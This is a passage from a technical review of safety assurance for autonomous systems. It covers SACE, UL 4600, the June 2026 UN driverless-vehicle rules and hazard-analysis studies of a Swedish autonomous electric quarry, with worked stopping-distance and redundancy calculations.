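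Several projects have applied the objectives, but the Safety Critical Systems Club considers their theoretical basis much stronger than their practical one. The table uses the wording of version 3, from January 2022. The club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) appeared on 2 February 2024 with the same stated aim and scope. Version 3 included detailed comparisons with AMLAS, UL 4600 and other guidance. Later editions omit these because the club now has enough confidence in the content, but the club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024) preserves them as supporting material. In May 2026, the web page of the club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still presented version 3 and described it as a first step towards recognised good practice.

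### Redundant detectors and shared causes

Even if every component meets its specification, an engineer cannot simply combine the figures to find out how safe the machine is. Suppose that the hauler has two pedestrian detectors and brakes if either of them reports a person. Each misses 1 person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss the same person is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

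or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as dust thick enough to hide a person from either sensor. These shared misses occur in 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of cases. The remaining misses still coincide now and then by chance, in 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081 of cases. The total is

0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. The pair is therefore a hundred times worse than the first calculation suggests, although each detector still misses exactly 1 person in 1,000.

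A third detector with the same weakness would leave the result at about 1 in 10,000. To reach even 2 in a million with two detectors, the engineers would have to reduce the share of misses that have a common cause from a tenth to a thousandth.

The result also depends on how the machine combines the two detectors' outputs. If the hauler braked only when both detectors reported a person, perhaps to avoid needless stops, it would fail to brake whenever either of them missed someone, which is nearly 2 cases in 1,000. SMIRK similarly brakes only if its radar, network and safety cage all accept a pedestrian.

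Learned components can easily share causes of failure. The Safety Critical Systems Club thinks that machine learning may make it easier to produce separate channels than conventional programming does, but warns that channels trained on much of the same data may not be diverse enough. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having different teams develop the components or writing a different specification for each, and acknowledge that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. Weather can also remove redundancy. In the club's example, a machine has several types of sensor, some of which work poorly in fog. Fog alone may not make the machine unsafe, but one more failure while it is foggy can.

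A fairly modest test could reveal a shared cause. In 100,000 encounters, two independent detectors would both miss the same person 0.1 times on average, while detectors that share a tenth of their misses would do so about ten times. But the test has to include the thick dust, so someone must think of that condition beforehand.

### From the operating domain to hazardous decisions

SACE gives engineers a systematic way to look for such conditions and to decide what the machine should do about them. It has eight stages:

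1. Operating context: define what the machine does autonomously, its operating domain and the scenarios it will meet there.
2. Hazardous scenarios: find the decisions that could lead to harm.
3. Safe operating concept: specify how the whole machine must behave.
4. Safety requirements: break that specification down for each tier of the design.
5. Design: justify the design decisions at each tier.
6. Hazardous failures: work out how the chosen design could fail, and respond.
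7. Out-of-context operation: keep the machine safe when it leaves its domain.
8. Verification: show by testing or proof that the machine meets the requirements.

Each stage produces part of an argument, written in Goal Structuring Notation, and developers return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. Version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage of the 2022 original.

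The main difficulty in the first stage is deciding how much detail to include. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose operating domain lists walls and doors but not what they are made of. As a result, nobody might notice that the robot's laser scanner cannot detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus that drives among pedestrians, they recommend listing children and adults separately. But if engineers record too much detail, there are too many combinations to analyse.

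In the second stage, the engineers follow each scenario to the points where the machine has to choose between actions. At each point they combine the real situation, the software's representation of it, and the available options. If a person is on the track and the detector has reported it, the hauler can continue, slow down, steer around the person or stop. If the detector has missed the person, the hauler cannot choose to steer around them, and slowing down only makes the collision less severe. False reports can also cause harm. If a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the driver behind may not expect it to stop and may run into it.

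The engineers then write each hazardous scenario in three parts: what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision. For example, the hauler is following its track, a person is on the track, and the hauler keeps its speed. They leave out what the software detected, because a detection error is only one possible cause. The hauler would be just as dangerous if the detector had worked and the planning software had not used its output. A decision to change nothing can be hazardous, as when an insulin pump detects a patient's rising blood sugar and does not change the infusion rate.

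### The safe operating concept

The safe operating concept specifies how the machine must behave for the risk in these scenarios to be acceptable. It contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", a set of safety requirements and, where necessary, one or more reduced operating domains.

The requirements describe behaviour visible from outside the machine, such as "The hauler shall stop before it reaches a person on the track." Engineers derive requirements about brake pressure later, once they know the design. They must also state and validate the assumptions behind each requirement, such as how well the machine brakes on a given surface.

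Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hauler takes half a second to react and that wet gravel lets it brake at 2 m/s². From a speed of v metres per second, it then stops within

0.5v + v²/4 metres.

At 30 km/h the hauler's stopping distance is about 21.5 m, which is acceptable if the detector reliably recognises people 40 m away. In light dust, the detector might recognise them reliably only up to 12 m away. The hauler must then travel no faster than 6 m/s, or just under 22 km/h, and even that speed leaves no safety margin.

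The engineers could turn this into a reduced operating domain, which adds constraints under certain conditions, often a fault. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors and continues slowly on its short-range ones until it has taken its passengers somewhere safe. The alternative is to keep the full domain but reduce what the machine does. A car that enters emergency roadworks could continue to drive itself at a lower speed, or it could keep only its lane-keeping function and hand the rest to the driver, who would have to be ready to take over.

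The definition of "sufficiently safe" is the least settled part, and SACE takes it as an input. Hawkins and colleagues describe a public consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The consultation asked whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Another proposal is to judge the car in specific scenarios, so that a good average cannot hide a high risk to one group. Judging by scenario would have exposed the weakness of SMIRK's detector with the construction worker.

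### Requirements at each tier

Engineers cannot build a requirement such as "stop before reaching a person" directly, so they divide the machine into tiers, each more detailed than the last, and derive new requirements at every tier. The top tier is the whole hauler. The next tier might contain sensing, control and actuation, and control might divide into perception, decision and planning. Some branches end early because the company buys a finished component, such as a camera, and does not design its parts. If a branch ends in a learned component, engineers can apply AMLAS to that component.

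At each tier, the engineers have to explain why the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones, and a spreadsheet entry linking the two does not explain this. In the example above, they might allot 0.3 s of the half-second reaction time to detecting the person and deciding to brake, and 0.2 s to engaging the brakes. Suppose the available brakes need 0.7 s to engage. The reaction time becomes 1 s, so at 6 m/s the hauler needs 15 m to stop but has only 12 m. It hits the person even though the detector meets its requirement and the brakes meet the supplier's specification.

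The engineers could look for faster brakes, extend the detector's range or lower the speed limit in dust to under 19 km/h. Hawkins and colleagues expect such revisions when a third-party component falls short, and require the engineers to keep every changed requirement traceable to the safe operating concept. Without that link, the team that buys the brakes would have no reason to tell the team that sets the speed limit about a change.

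The design at each tier needs both fault tolerance and robustness. Fault tolerance deals with failures that the engineers anticipated, such as a broken sensor, and can build in specific checks for. Robustness deals with surroundings that they did not anticipate, and usually depends on redundancy, with the weaknesses described above. An independent monitor can also check the machine's behaviour against set limits while it operates, though someone has to define those limits correctly. The design of a high-risk system may need a reviewer from another organisation.

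A design can satisfy every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions. Engineers therefore examine each tier for hazardous failures. One common method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), uses guide words to prompt questions about possible deviations. For a detector, "less" could mean that it reports fewer people than are present, and "part of" that it detects only someone's legs. Hawkins and colleagues suggest additional guide words for autonomous systems, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". A simple checker would probably miss the second kind of error. When engineers change the design to prevent a failure, they have to repeat the analysis, because the change may introduce another.

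Verification also takes place at every tier. Testing can use the real machine but covers only a sample of situations. Simulation can cover more situations, including dangerous ones, but its results are useful only if they carry over to the real world. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds throughout a model of the machine, but a proof about braking that assumes dry gravel is of little use when the gravel is wet. Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining formal verification with testing.

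### Leaving the operating domain

The seventh stage requires engineers to show that the machine detects the limits of its operating domain, leaves the domain safely and remains sufficiently safe outside it.

It can be difficult to detect when a system is leaving its operating domain, even if the rule is simple. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, and is working when rain gradually turns to sleet. A machine may also have no sensor for the relevant condition and need a substitute. A car could use its automatic wipers switching to their fast setting as the limit for heavy rain, provided that this happens before the true limit. Measurements are noisy and arrive late, so a drone that is safe in winds of up to 15 km/h might use 12 km/h as its limit. It may also need a delay before it resumes operating as if inside the domain, or it could switch back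 and forth with every gust.

Crossing the edge often means changing who is in control. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that navigates itself in wide channels and hands over to its crew in narrow ones. The ship could keep control too long where the channel narrows, or hand over in open water when the crew is not ready. If the waterway varies in width, this risk recurs several times in one voyage, and taking a route through wider channels might improve safety more than better handover software would.

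Once outside, the machine needs a fallback, which SACE calls a minimum risk strategy. The simplest is to go back, as an underwater vehicle can do by rising when it has sunk too deep. A car in a flash flood may not be able to return to normal conditions by itself, so its developers have to decide in advance what it should do instead. Stopping can be dangerous, for example on a level crossing or in a motorway lane, and a drone blown out to sea would land in the water. For some machines the fallback is a set of priorities, as with a satellite that turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and waits for commands.

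The system can also hand control to a human, but this needs its own safety evidence. Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. A hauler moving at 6 m/s covers 210 m in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, and they lose skills they rarely use. They may even override a machine that is behaving safely because they misunderstand what it is doing.

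The engineers who build a driverless car decide whether the risk from its fallback is acceptable, but the occupants and other road users bear that risk. Hawkins and colleagues want the developer to document and communicate the basis for this decision. After an accident, this record could show whether the company relied on users to take control when it knew they could not manage it.

### UL 4600 and evidence from operation

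*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes UL 4600 as a collection of good practices and prompts for building a safety case, which engineers can use to check whether they have considered a given problem. Unlike SACE, UL 4600 does not lead the developer through a sequence of stages. It also covers independent assessment. Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, which helped write the standard and advises developers on applying it, so they are well informed but have an interest in the standard's success.

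A list of prompts can help a team notice a hazard it has overlooked, and it suits companies that already have their own development process. It helps less with arranging the answers into one argument, which Wagner and Carlan's framework and SACE are intended to help with. A team could reasonably use SACE for the process, the objectives of SCSC-153 to check the evidence, and UL 4600 to look for omissions.

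The standard's most distinctive contribution is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows when a claim in the safety case may be false. Engineers usually collect the evidence supporting a claim before an assessment, but they keep measuring indicators after the machine enters service. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, near hits and traffic violations, measure harm or something close to it. Leading indicators, such as sensor faults and missed detections, may warn earlier. On the hauler, the near miss in the introduction would count towards a lagging indicator. A useful leading indicator would be how often the detector first reports a person at less than 12 m in dust, because the speed limit depends on that distance.

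If an indicator shows that a claim no longer holds, the developer has to find out why and correct either the system or the argument, and may have to ground the fleet in the meantime. Wagner and Carlan therefore recommend a "live" safety case with links to current test results and fleet data, so that engineers can see which claims a change affects. A live case is particularly useful for vehicles that receive frequent software updates.

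They also concede that a developer cannot collect enough crash data before release to prove that a vehicle is safer than human drivers. Their approach, called positive trust balance, bases the release decision on validation, careful engineering, a sound safety culture and a commitment to monitor the vehicles afterwards. This is realistic, because statistical proof would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but it means that other road users take part in the remaining test. Wagner and Carlan reject the argument that a developer can set low initial standards because later updates will fix the problems. Someone outside the company still needs to be able to check the standards it set.

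### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted global rules for fully automated driving systems. The rules take two parallel forms because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union. The Global Technical Regulation is also open to countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States, Canada and China, which have to write its contents into their own law before manufacturers there must comply.

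All of these countries support the rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported in June that entry into force was about a month away. The main duties fall on the manufacturer:

- It must run a safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system, and auditors must examine it.
- It must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver.
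- Its test environments, including simulators, must meet strict criteria for credibility.
- It must monitor the vehicles' performance on the road and report the results.
- Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data so that it is available for oversight.

The required demonstration is effectively a safety case, which the manufacturer has to support with a robust design and results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. An audit of the management system can also show that a company has a procedure for withdrawing a faulty detector and that staff follow it, but it cannot show how often the detector fails.

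The credibility criteria could have a considerable practical effect, because a manufacturer that wanted to rely on a simulator like SMIRK's would have to justify its simplifications, such as uniform radar signatures, to an authority. The duty to monitor is just as important, because monitoring can reveal that a simulation was wrong.

The comparison with a competent human driver is more open to interpretation. Hawkins and colleagues point out that human drivers vary enormously with age, health, experience and distraction. An automated car may also be much better than a person at keeping its distance but worse at recognising someone in unusual clothing. Whether it matches a competent driver then depends on whether the authority judges its average performance or its performance in each situation.

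Because the automated system performs the whole driving task, the manufacturer cannot count on the user to correct its mistakes the way SMIRK's hazard analysis did. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to cover automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. A manufacturer could hardly claim that a passenger in such a vehicle was supervising it. National law, such as the British authorisation scheme, still determines who may put the vehicle on the road and who pays after a crash.

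### The dispute over confirmation bias

Under SACE, UL 4600 and the UN rules, a developer argues that its own product is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to this approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of safety. She would rather have engineers put their effort into hazard analysis, in which they assume that the system can cause harm and look for the ways it could.

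The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that many of those involved had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm this belief.

The templates in SACE could encourage a similar attitude. One claim the developer must support is that the relevant operating scenarios "are completely and correctly identified". But Hawkins and colleagues state that nobody can list all the scenarios for an open environment such as a city street. A team with a deadline may be tempted to attach a review report to the claim and move on. However, SACE also requires hazard analysis at every tier and a separate argument for why the list of hazardous scenarios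 is good enough. Leveson's objection applies most strongly to a safety case written after the design is finished, which is not how SACE works.

Bloomfield and Rushby address the objection more directly in their approach, Assurance 2.0. The team writing a safety case searches for reasons why a claim might be false, called defeaters, and records them in the argument. The team must then refute each defeater, change the system or the claim, or justify accepting the remaining doubt. The defeaters stay in the safety case, so a reviewer can see which doubts came up and how the team dealt with them.

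In the hauler's safety case, for example, the claim that the hauler stops before reaching a person would have the defeater "the detector misses people who crouch in dust". The team could test this and, if it is true, lower the speed limit, improve the detector or exclude dusty conditions from the operating domain. Without the defeater, the team might accept a successful braking trial with a standing dummy as sufficient evidence.

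Recording defeaters is a good answer to the criticism that safety cases have no place for contrary evidence, but it does not remove the bias of the people who write them. A team that wants to finish can record weak defeaters and refute them easily. Independent reviewers help if they have the time and authority to add their own defeaters. Performance indicators also help, because the developer does not choose what happens on the road. Few controlled studies compare teams that use safety cases with teams that do not, so the dispute rests mainly on accident reports and psychological research on how people judge evidence.

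### Limits of scope

The two British guides acknowledge their limits. In SCSC-153, a platform is typically an individual vehicle rather than a swarm of cooperating vehicles. Its objectives cover interactions with other machines, including identical ones from the same manufacturer. But the Safety Critical Systems Club notes that the number of situations to test can grow very rapidly when several machines run different software versions, and that rival manufacturers may not want to share how their vehicles behave. A regulator could collect this information and test the vehicles together in simulation, if it were willing and able. Otherwise, each manufacturer can treat the other vehicles as unpredictable parts of the environment. SCSC-153 also says very little about legal requirements and leaves out organisational matters such as staff competence.

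SACE covers the development of a single system, including its interactions with other machines, but not the additional safety problems that arise when several autonomous systems collaborate. Hawkins and colleagues also leave out legal and ethical questions and operational safety management, which means keeping a machine safe once it is in service. For road vehicles, UL 4600's indicators and the UN duty to monitor partly cover operational safety. A quarry hauler falls outside the UN rules, and its manufacturer could follow SACE in full without examining how the quarry keeps its map up to date or staffs its supervision.

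## Case studies: hazards when autonomous machines work together

Because SACE does not cover collaborating systems, a quarry company also has to analyse its site as a whole. Researchers in Sweden have tried several methods of doing this on one type of quarry. How much an analyst can find out, and whether anyone can act on the findings, depends on who has authority over the whole system.

### Four degrees of authority

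The four types of system of systems in the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard (directed, acknowledged, collaborative and virtual) range from central control to none. They come from a scheme by the systems engineer Mark Maier, which lacked the acknowledged type.

In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, Sommerville points out that Maier considered collaboration important in every type, and finds it unclear how this led to the classification. This matters in practice because even in a quarry run as a directed system of systems, the server may not control the person who drives the wheel loader.

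The type of system of systems determines who can give a safety analyst information and who can order a change. The integrator of a directed site can demand braking data from the haulers' manufacturer and lower the speed limit the same day. In an acknowledged system, a change may have to wait until an owner agrees to it. Members of a collaborative system need common rules before they meet. In a virtual system, the analyst may not know which systems will interact.

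### Volvo's electric quarry

The SUCCESS Project Team (2020) worked from December 2018 to October 2020 on the safety of a quarry that Volvo Construction Equipment was redesigning around electric machines. The team came from Mälardalen University, Volvo and the safety firm Safety Integrity. Volvo aimed to cut the carbon emissions of quarries by up to 95% and the total cost of ownership by up to 25%.

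At this quarry, an excavator feeds blasted rock into a mobile crusher. A fleet of up to eight battery-powered autonomous haulers carries the crushed rock to a second, stationary crusher. The haulers either queue under the mobile crusher's conveyor belt or go to a wheel loader, which fills them one at a time. People drive the excavator and the wheel loader. Empty haulers wait at a decision point until the fleet server sends them a mission, which may also be to charge or park.

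The machines depend heavily on one another's data. The wheel loader's driver sets a loading point on a screen in the cab, and the loader sends the coordinates to the site server. The fleet management software turns them into a mission for a particular hauler, while the traffic management software is meant to keep the machines apart. If the coordinates are wrong, a hauler that is working correctly will drive to the wrong place.

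Noise can prevent workers on the site from hearing an approaching machine, and they may not be able to tell what state a hauler is in. A rescue crew coming for an injured worker is also in danger unless somebody switches the haulers off.

The SUCCESS team concentrated on five situations: a person taking control of a hauler, people and machines working close together, congestion at places such as the loading point, virtual boundaries around dangerous areas, and changes to the site after a failure or a change in demand.

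### Three runs in the simulator

The team adapted simulators that normally train drivers of Volvo machines. Its model of the quarry had three autonomous haulers, two loading sites, a dump site, two charging stations and a network of paths. Each path had a speed and a maximum number of haulers. When a hauler reached the end of a path, the simulated fleet manager checked its mission and let the hauler continue when the next path was available. The haulers also had collision avoidance meant to keep them a set distance apart.

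The published runs used two haulers. In the normal run, both completed their missions without a collision or a deadlock. In the first faulty run, the second hauler's mission contained a wrong path. It found another route, took longer and finished safely, but the team notes that the hauler could have caused an accident if anyone else had been on the unplanned path.

In the second faulty run, the first hauler received a path that the other was using, and the two collided head-on. Collision avoidance was present but had too little time to stop the hauler on a fast path. Up to three haulers could use this path at once, so the limit on numbers would not have kept a second hauler out.

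If a hauler needs 16 m to stop for a rock, it and an identical hauler coming the other way need 32 m between them to stop without colliding. A test of one hauler against a parked obstacle could easily miss this hazard.

The runs show that a wrong mission can defeat collision avoidance, and that the harm depends on where the other machines are. The team reports only one run for each fault, and the missions involved only haulers, so the results do not show how often this would happen. The path data also need correcting before reuse. They list speeds of 20 and 50 metres per second, but the team probably meant km/h, since 50 metres per second is 180 km/h and the team elsewhere limits haulers entering the loading zone to 20 km/h.

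### STPA and the takeover of a hauler

A simulator can only test the faults that people specify. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding those faults. It treats accidents as the result of unsafe control actions, which can occur even when no component has failed. Baumgart and Punnekkat's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* applies STPA to a remote operator taking a hauler out of the autonomous fleet, for example for repair.

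1. The analysts list the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. The losses here are harm to people and damage to equipment. One of the hazards is a hauler entering a dangerous area.
2. They draw who controls what. For the takeover, the diagram includes the operator's message "request control" to the fleet server and the server's message "approve checkout", which switches the hauler to remote mode.
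3. They examine every message with four prompts. What if it is missing? What if it comes when it shouldn't? What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? What if it stops too soon or lasts too long?
4. For each unsafe control action, they look for causes and work out how it could lead to a loss.

Even this simplified case produced 15 unsafe control actions. In one of them, the server sends "approve checkout" during normal work although nobody has asked for control. The hauler switches to remote mode as designed and may then be moving with no controller connected. An engineer who examined only the hauler would conclude that it had responded correctly to a valid command.

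The results depend on what the analysts assume about the purpose of a message. Baumgart and Punnekkat judge that a late request for control would at worst frustrate the operator. This is reasonable for a routine repair, but if the operator is the fallback for a hauler heading towards a person, a late request could be fatal.

STPA also examines one control action at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations. Baumgart and Punnekkat are particularly concerned about systems that have conflicting information about the state of the site, messages that leave two systems waiting for each other, and safe states that a machine cannot reach.

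As a remedy, the analysts add a model of each system's states, using Petri nets. In these diagrams, circles stand for states, rectangles for the transitions between them, and a marker shows the system's current state. The analysts draw separate nets for the hauler, the handset and the fleet server. They then join the nets, check that the normal procedure works, and run the combined model with different message delays.

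One run described in the SUCCESS team's report got stuck with the hauler marked as both autonomous and remote-controlled. A real hauler cannot be in both modes, but the result led the analysts to a realistic sequence in which an operator hands a hauler back by mistake and immediately requests it again. The server has already sent the hauler a command to return to autonomous mode, and the messages cross. The server and the hauler can then have conflicting information about who is in control, even though every message was legitimate when sent. Possible remedies include confirming critical messages and adding a safe intermediate state.

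The joined model runs as intended only after manual adjustment, which can introduce errors. The model also grows quickly, and the published version covers one hauler with two states, far fewer than a real hauler has.

The SUCCESS team compared what STPA had found with a classification of emergent hazards by the engineer Patrick Redmond. The table adds invented examples.

| Type of emergent hazard | Example in a quarry | Does STPA find it? |
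|---|---|---|
| Interface: a fault passes from one system to another | The loader sends a wrong position and a hauler drives there | Yes |
| Interoperability: the receiver misunderstands a message | Two manufacturers use different map coordinates | Yes, if analysts add a prompt for it |
| Resource: systems compete for something they share | Video traffic delays a stop order on the wireless network | Not directly |
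| Proximity: machines or people come too close | Two haulers arrive at the same loading point | Not directly |
| Reconfiguration: the site changes | A new route crosses a footpath | Only to a limited extent |

The gap in handling reconfiguration is serious for a quarry, where routes and loading points can change daily. After such a change, the analysts would have to revisit the whole control diagram and re-examine the control actions.

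### HAZOP and fault trees

*System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA for Advanced Quarry*, by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, applies HAZOP's guide words to eight systems in the electric quarry and to the messages between them. For a message, "late" means it arrives too late to be useful, "more" means it goes to too many receivers or is repeated, and "other than" means its content or destination is wrong.

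Using the guide word "other than", the analysts found that a mission could reach the wrong hauler. That hauler would carry out the mission correctly and could drive into an area where people are working. Its own safety case would include no failure that explained any resulting accident.

The remedy in the published table is less convincing. Ul Muram and colleagues name two causes, a wrong command from a person and a failure of the site management system to detect a command. They recommend an efficient networking protocol, but this would not stop a wrong command from reaching the hauler. Checking that the mission fits the hauler's position, or requiring a second confirmation from the sender, would address wrong commands more directly.

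HAZOP works forwards from a deviation to its consequences, while a fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome to its causes. The tree joins causes with "and" where all of them are necessary and "or" where one is enough. Ul Muram and colleagues chose human injury, machine damage and mission failure as the outcomes to analyse. In the injury tree, they traced a hauler's collision back to causes including lost messages, bad weather, failed sensors and mechanical faults.

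The quarry study ranks communication failure as the most vulnerable point, followed by sensor failure. This ranking is a judgement, because the study gives no failure rates. The study also removes events that occur more than once in the trees, which makes the trees easier to read. But repeated events deserve attention, since a single network failure can disable several safeguards at once.

### Illustration: a safety zone that is too short

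A delayed message can be dangerous even when the delay is within its specification. Suppose every worker in a quarry carries a tracking device, and when a hauler comes within 20 m of a worker, a server sends it a stop command. The worker is behind a pile of rock, so the hauler's own detector cannot detect them.

The hauler travels at 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h, and brakes at 2 m/s². Once it starts to brake, it needs

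8² / (2 × 2) = 16 m

to stop, which leaves 4 m of the safety zone. But the network's specification permits a message delay of 1 s, and the hauler covers another 8 m in that time. It now needs

8 + 16 = 24 m.

The hauler is still moving at 4 m/s when it reaches the worker. Its brakes and the network each meet their specifications, and the zone is as large as the site plan requires.

There are three simple remedies. The site planner could extend the zone to at least 24 m, the network supplier could guarantee a delay of no more than 0.5 s, or the fleet's operator could reduce the speed to 7.1 m/s. A different company might have to make each change, and no company has a reason to act if it looks only at its own specification.

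Even a 24 m zone is enough only if the worker stands still. The hauler takes five seconds to stop, including the delay. A worker who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time, so the zone would have to be 31.5 m.

A larger zone also does not help if the stop order never arrives. When the hauler receives no order, it cannot detect whether the server sent none or the network failed. It would be safer for the server to send permission to proceed at short intervals and for the hauler to stop whenever that permission does not arrive.

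### SafeSoS

To do this calculation, engineers need the delay, the braking distance and the size of the zone recorded in one place. *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, describes SafeSoS, a process that organises such information on three levels.

The macro level covers the whole site, including its boundary, the weather, situations such as the morning start-up, and the people who may be present. These people include visitors and rescue teams, who don't know how the machines behave. The meso level covers the interactions between machines and people. The micro level describes a single machine, but only the details that matter to the others, such as how it carries out a remote emergency stop.

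In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat recommend starting with interviews and brainstorming meetings to rank the possible losses. Analysts then apply HAZOP's guide words at each level. At the macro level, "late" might mean that nobody notices an intruder in time, and at the meso level that a hauler's position reaches the server too late. "More" can mean that the site has more machines than it had at the start of the day.

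In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat use the process to compare two designs for the remote takeover. In the first, the operator's handset sends the fleet server a request to release the hauler. In the second, the handset contacts the hauler, which then sends the request to the server. The analysts drew the messages in sequence diagrams, and a short program converted these into a table for recording possible failures, causes and effects.

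The table also records where a failure happens. If the handset connects to the wrong hauler, the severity is 9 out of 10 in an area where people service machines and 6 at a charging station, where the hauler would damage equipment and interrupt production. The second design needs fewer messages, but a faulty hauler could request its own release.

Both designs have a hazard that would not appear in an analysis of the hauler alone. The server may release the hauler before the handset connects to it. The emergency button in the control room stops haulers connected to the server, and the button on the handset stops the hauler connected to the handset. A hauler connected to neither may not respond to either button, even though both work. One way to remove this hazard would be to keep the hauler's parking brake on until the new controller has confirmed the connection.

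The method follows a fault only through the systems in a given diagram. If bad data passes from the wheel loader to the site server, the fleet server, and then a hauler, the analysts may miss it unless their diagram shows the whole chain.

### The hazard ontology

In *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, Adach, Ali and colleagues use an ontology, a fixed set of eleven concepts and fourteen relations, to describe how an accident comes about. The analyst has to name the objects involved, their roles and weaknesses, the event that starts the sequence, the hazard and the victim.

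In one example, the wheel loader and dump trucks in a quarry all drive themselves. An operator tries to update the loader, but the update fails. The loader malfunctions and sends outdated data to the other machines, and a dump truck runs into it. An analysis of the truck alone could find that its brakes, steering and software all worked, and miss that the accident began with maintenance on the loader.

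The ontology requires the analyst to fill in steps that a brief entry such as "collision with loader" would leave out. It could also help companies that use different words for the same thing. But Adach and colleagues present only three scenarios, each already complete with its cause and outcome, so their study is better evidence of how well the ontology describes a hazard than of how many unknown hazards it would uncover. They also report that the method produces a vast amount of data, which they were developing software to manage.

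### How well tested the methods are

All these quarry studies come from Mälardalen University and its partners and concern similar sites. Most of the analysts had developed or adapted the method they applied. They knew its strengths and the quarry well, which probably helped them find hazards. A contractor with a week to analyse an unfamiliar site might find far fewer.

None of the studies compared the hazards that independent teams found in the same quarry using different methods, so it is impossible to say which method finds the most hazards or whether combining methods would justify the extra work. For now, it seems sensible to use STPA or SafeSoS for the messages, a state model for changes of control, and a separate search for hazards arising from proximity and shared resources.

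The published support for these methods still consists mainly of worked examples and simulations. Ul Muram and colleagues describe the electric quarry as operational, but the SUCCESS team tested its faulty missions only in the simulator. A field study could compare the hazards that analysts predicted with the near misses later recorded at a working site. Mining companies with long experience of autonomous trucks should have suitable records.

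### Assurance during operation

A quarry changes too often for a safety analysis made before it opens to remain valid. One way to keep track of the changes is to give each system a safety contract, which states what the system guarantees and what it assumes about the others. In the illustration, the hauler's contract could guarantee that it stops within 20 m, assuming that orders arrive within 0.5 s. The network's contract guarantees delivery only within 1 s, a mismatch that can be found by comparing the two contracts before a hauler moves.

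The SUCCESS team also used contracts to monitor the simulated site. The software compared values such as speed and position with the ranges in the contracts and flagged deviations. On a real site, an operator could respond to longer message delays by slowing the haulers.

Fixed contracts work best when the integrator knows all the members in advance. Baumgart and colleagues note that systems without a central coordinator may have to negotiate safety while they operate. Conditional safety certificates are a proposed way of doing this. Engineers approve several guarantees beforehand, each with its own conditions, and the machines check which conditions currently hold. With the 20 m zone and a worker who stands still, a hauler's certificate might permit:

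- 8 m/s if messages arrive within 0.5 s;
- 7.1 m/s if they arrive within 1 s;
- 5.7 m/s if they arrive within 2 s;
- no autonomous movement otherwise.

The hauler can then join a site with a slower network without a new analysis. But the engineers still have to foresee the conditions that matter, and the other systems have to report them correctly. If the network reports a delay of 0.5 s when the actual delay is 1 s, the original hazard returns even though the certificate is valid.

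Geofences, virtual boundaries that restrict where machines may go, control the hazard more directly. The SUCCESS team distinguishes four kinds. Static geofences surround fixed places, such as a store of explosives. Dynamic ones move or appear when needed, for instance around a hauler with a faulty sensor. Periodic ones apply at certain times, such as the end of the working day. Conditional ones allow entry only under certain conditions; for example, a hauler whose path is blocked may leave that path only behind a human-driven vehicle.

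Only one hauler at a time may enter the geofenced area at the loading point. A second hauler that reaches the entrance must request permission from the server and wait until the first has left. Entry is forbidden by default, which is safer when messages are lost because a hauler that loses contact with the server stays outside.

A geofence can be no more reliable than its position data and map. In the near miss described in the introduction, a temporary geofence around the crusher would have kept the hauler away, but only if someone had entered the repair on the server's map. The team's geofences met coarse accuracy requirements in the simulator, but they wanted a more detailed evaluation before using the geofences in real machines.

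The last step is to update the safety case. The SUCCESS team linked its contracts to a safety case in an editing program called OpenCert. When data from the simulated site differed from the contracts, the software could change the values and the matching text in the argument. This keeps the safety case up to date, but it could also hide a problem. If the measured delay rises from 0.5 s to 1 s, correcting the number makes the document accurate but leaves the safety zone too short. Someone has to judge whether the claim still holds before the haulers continue.

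### Truck platoons

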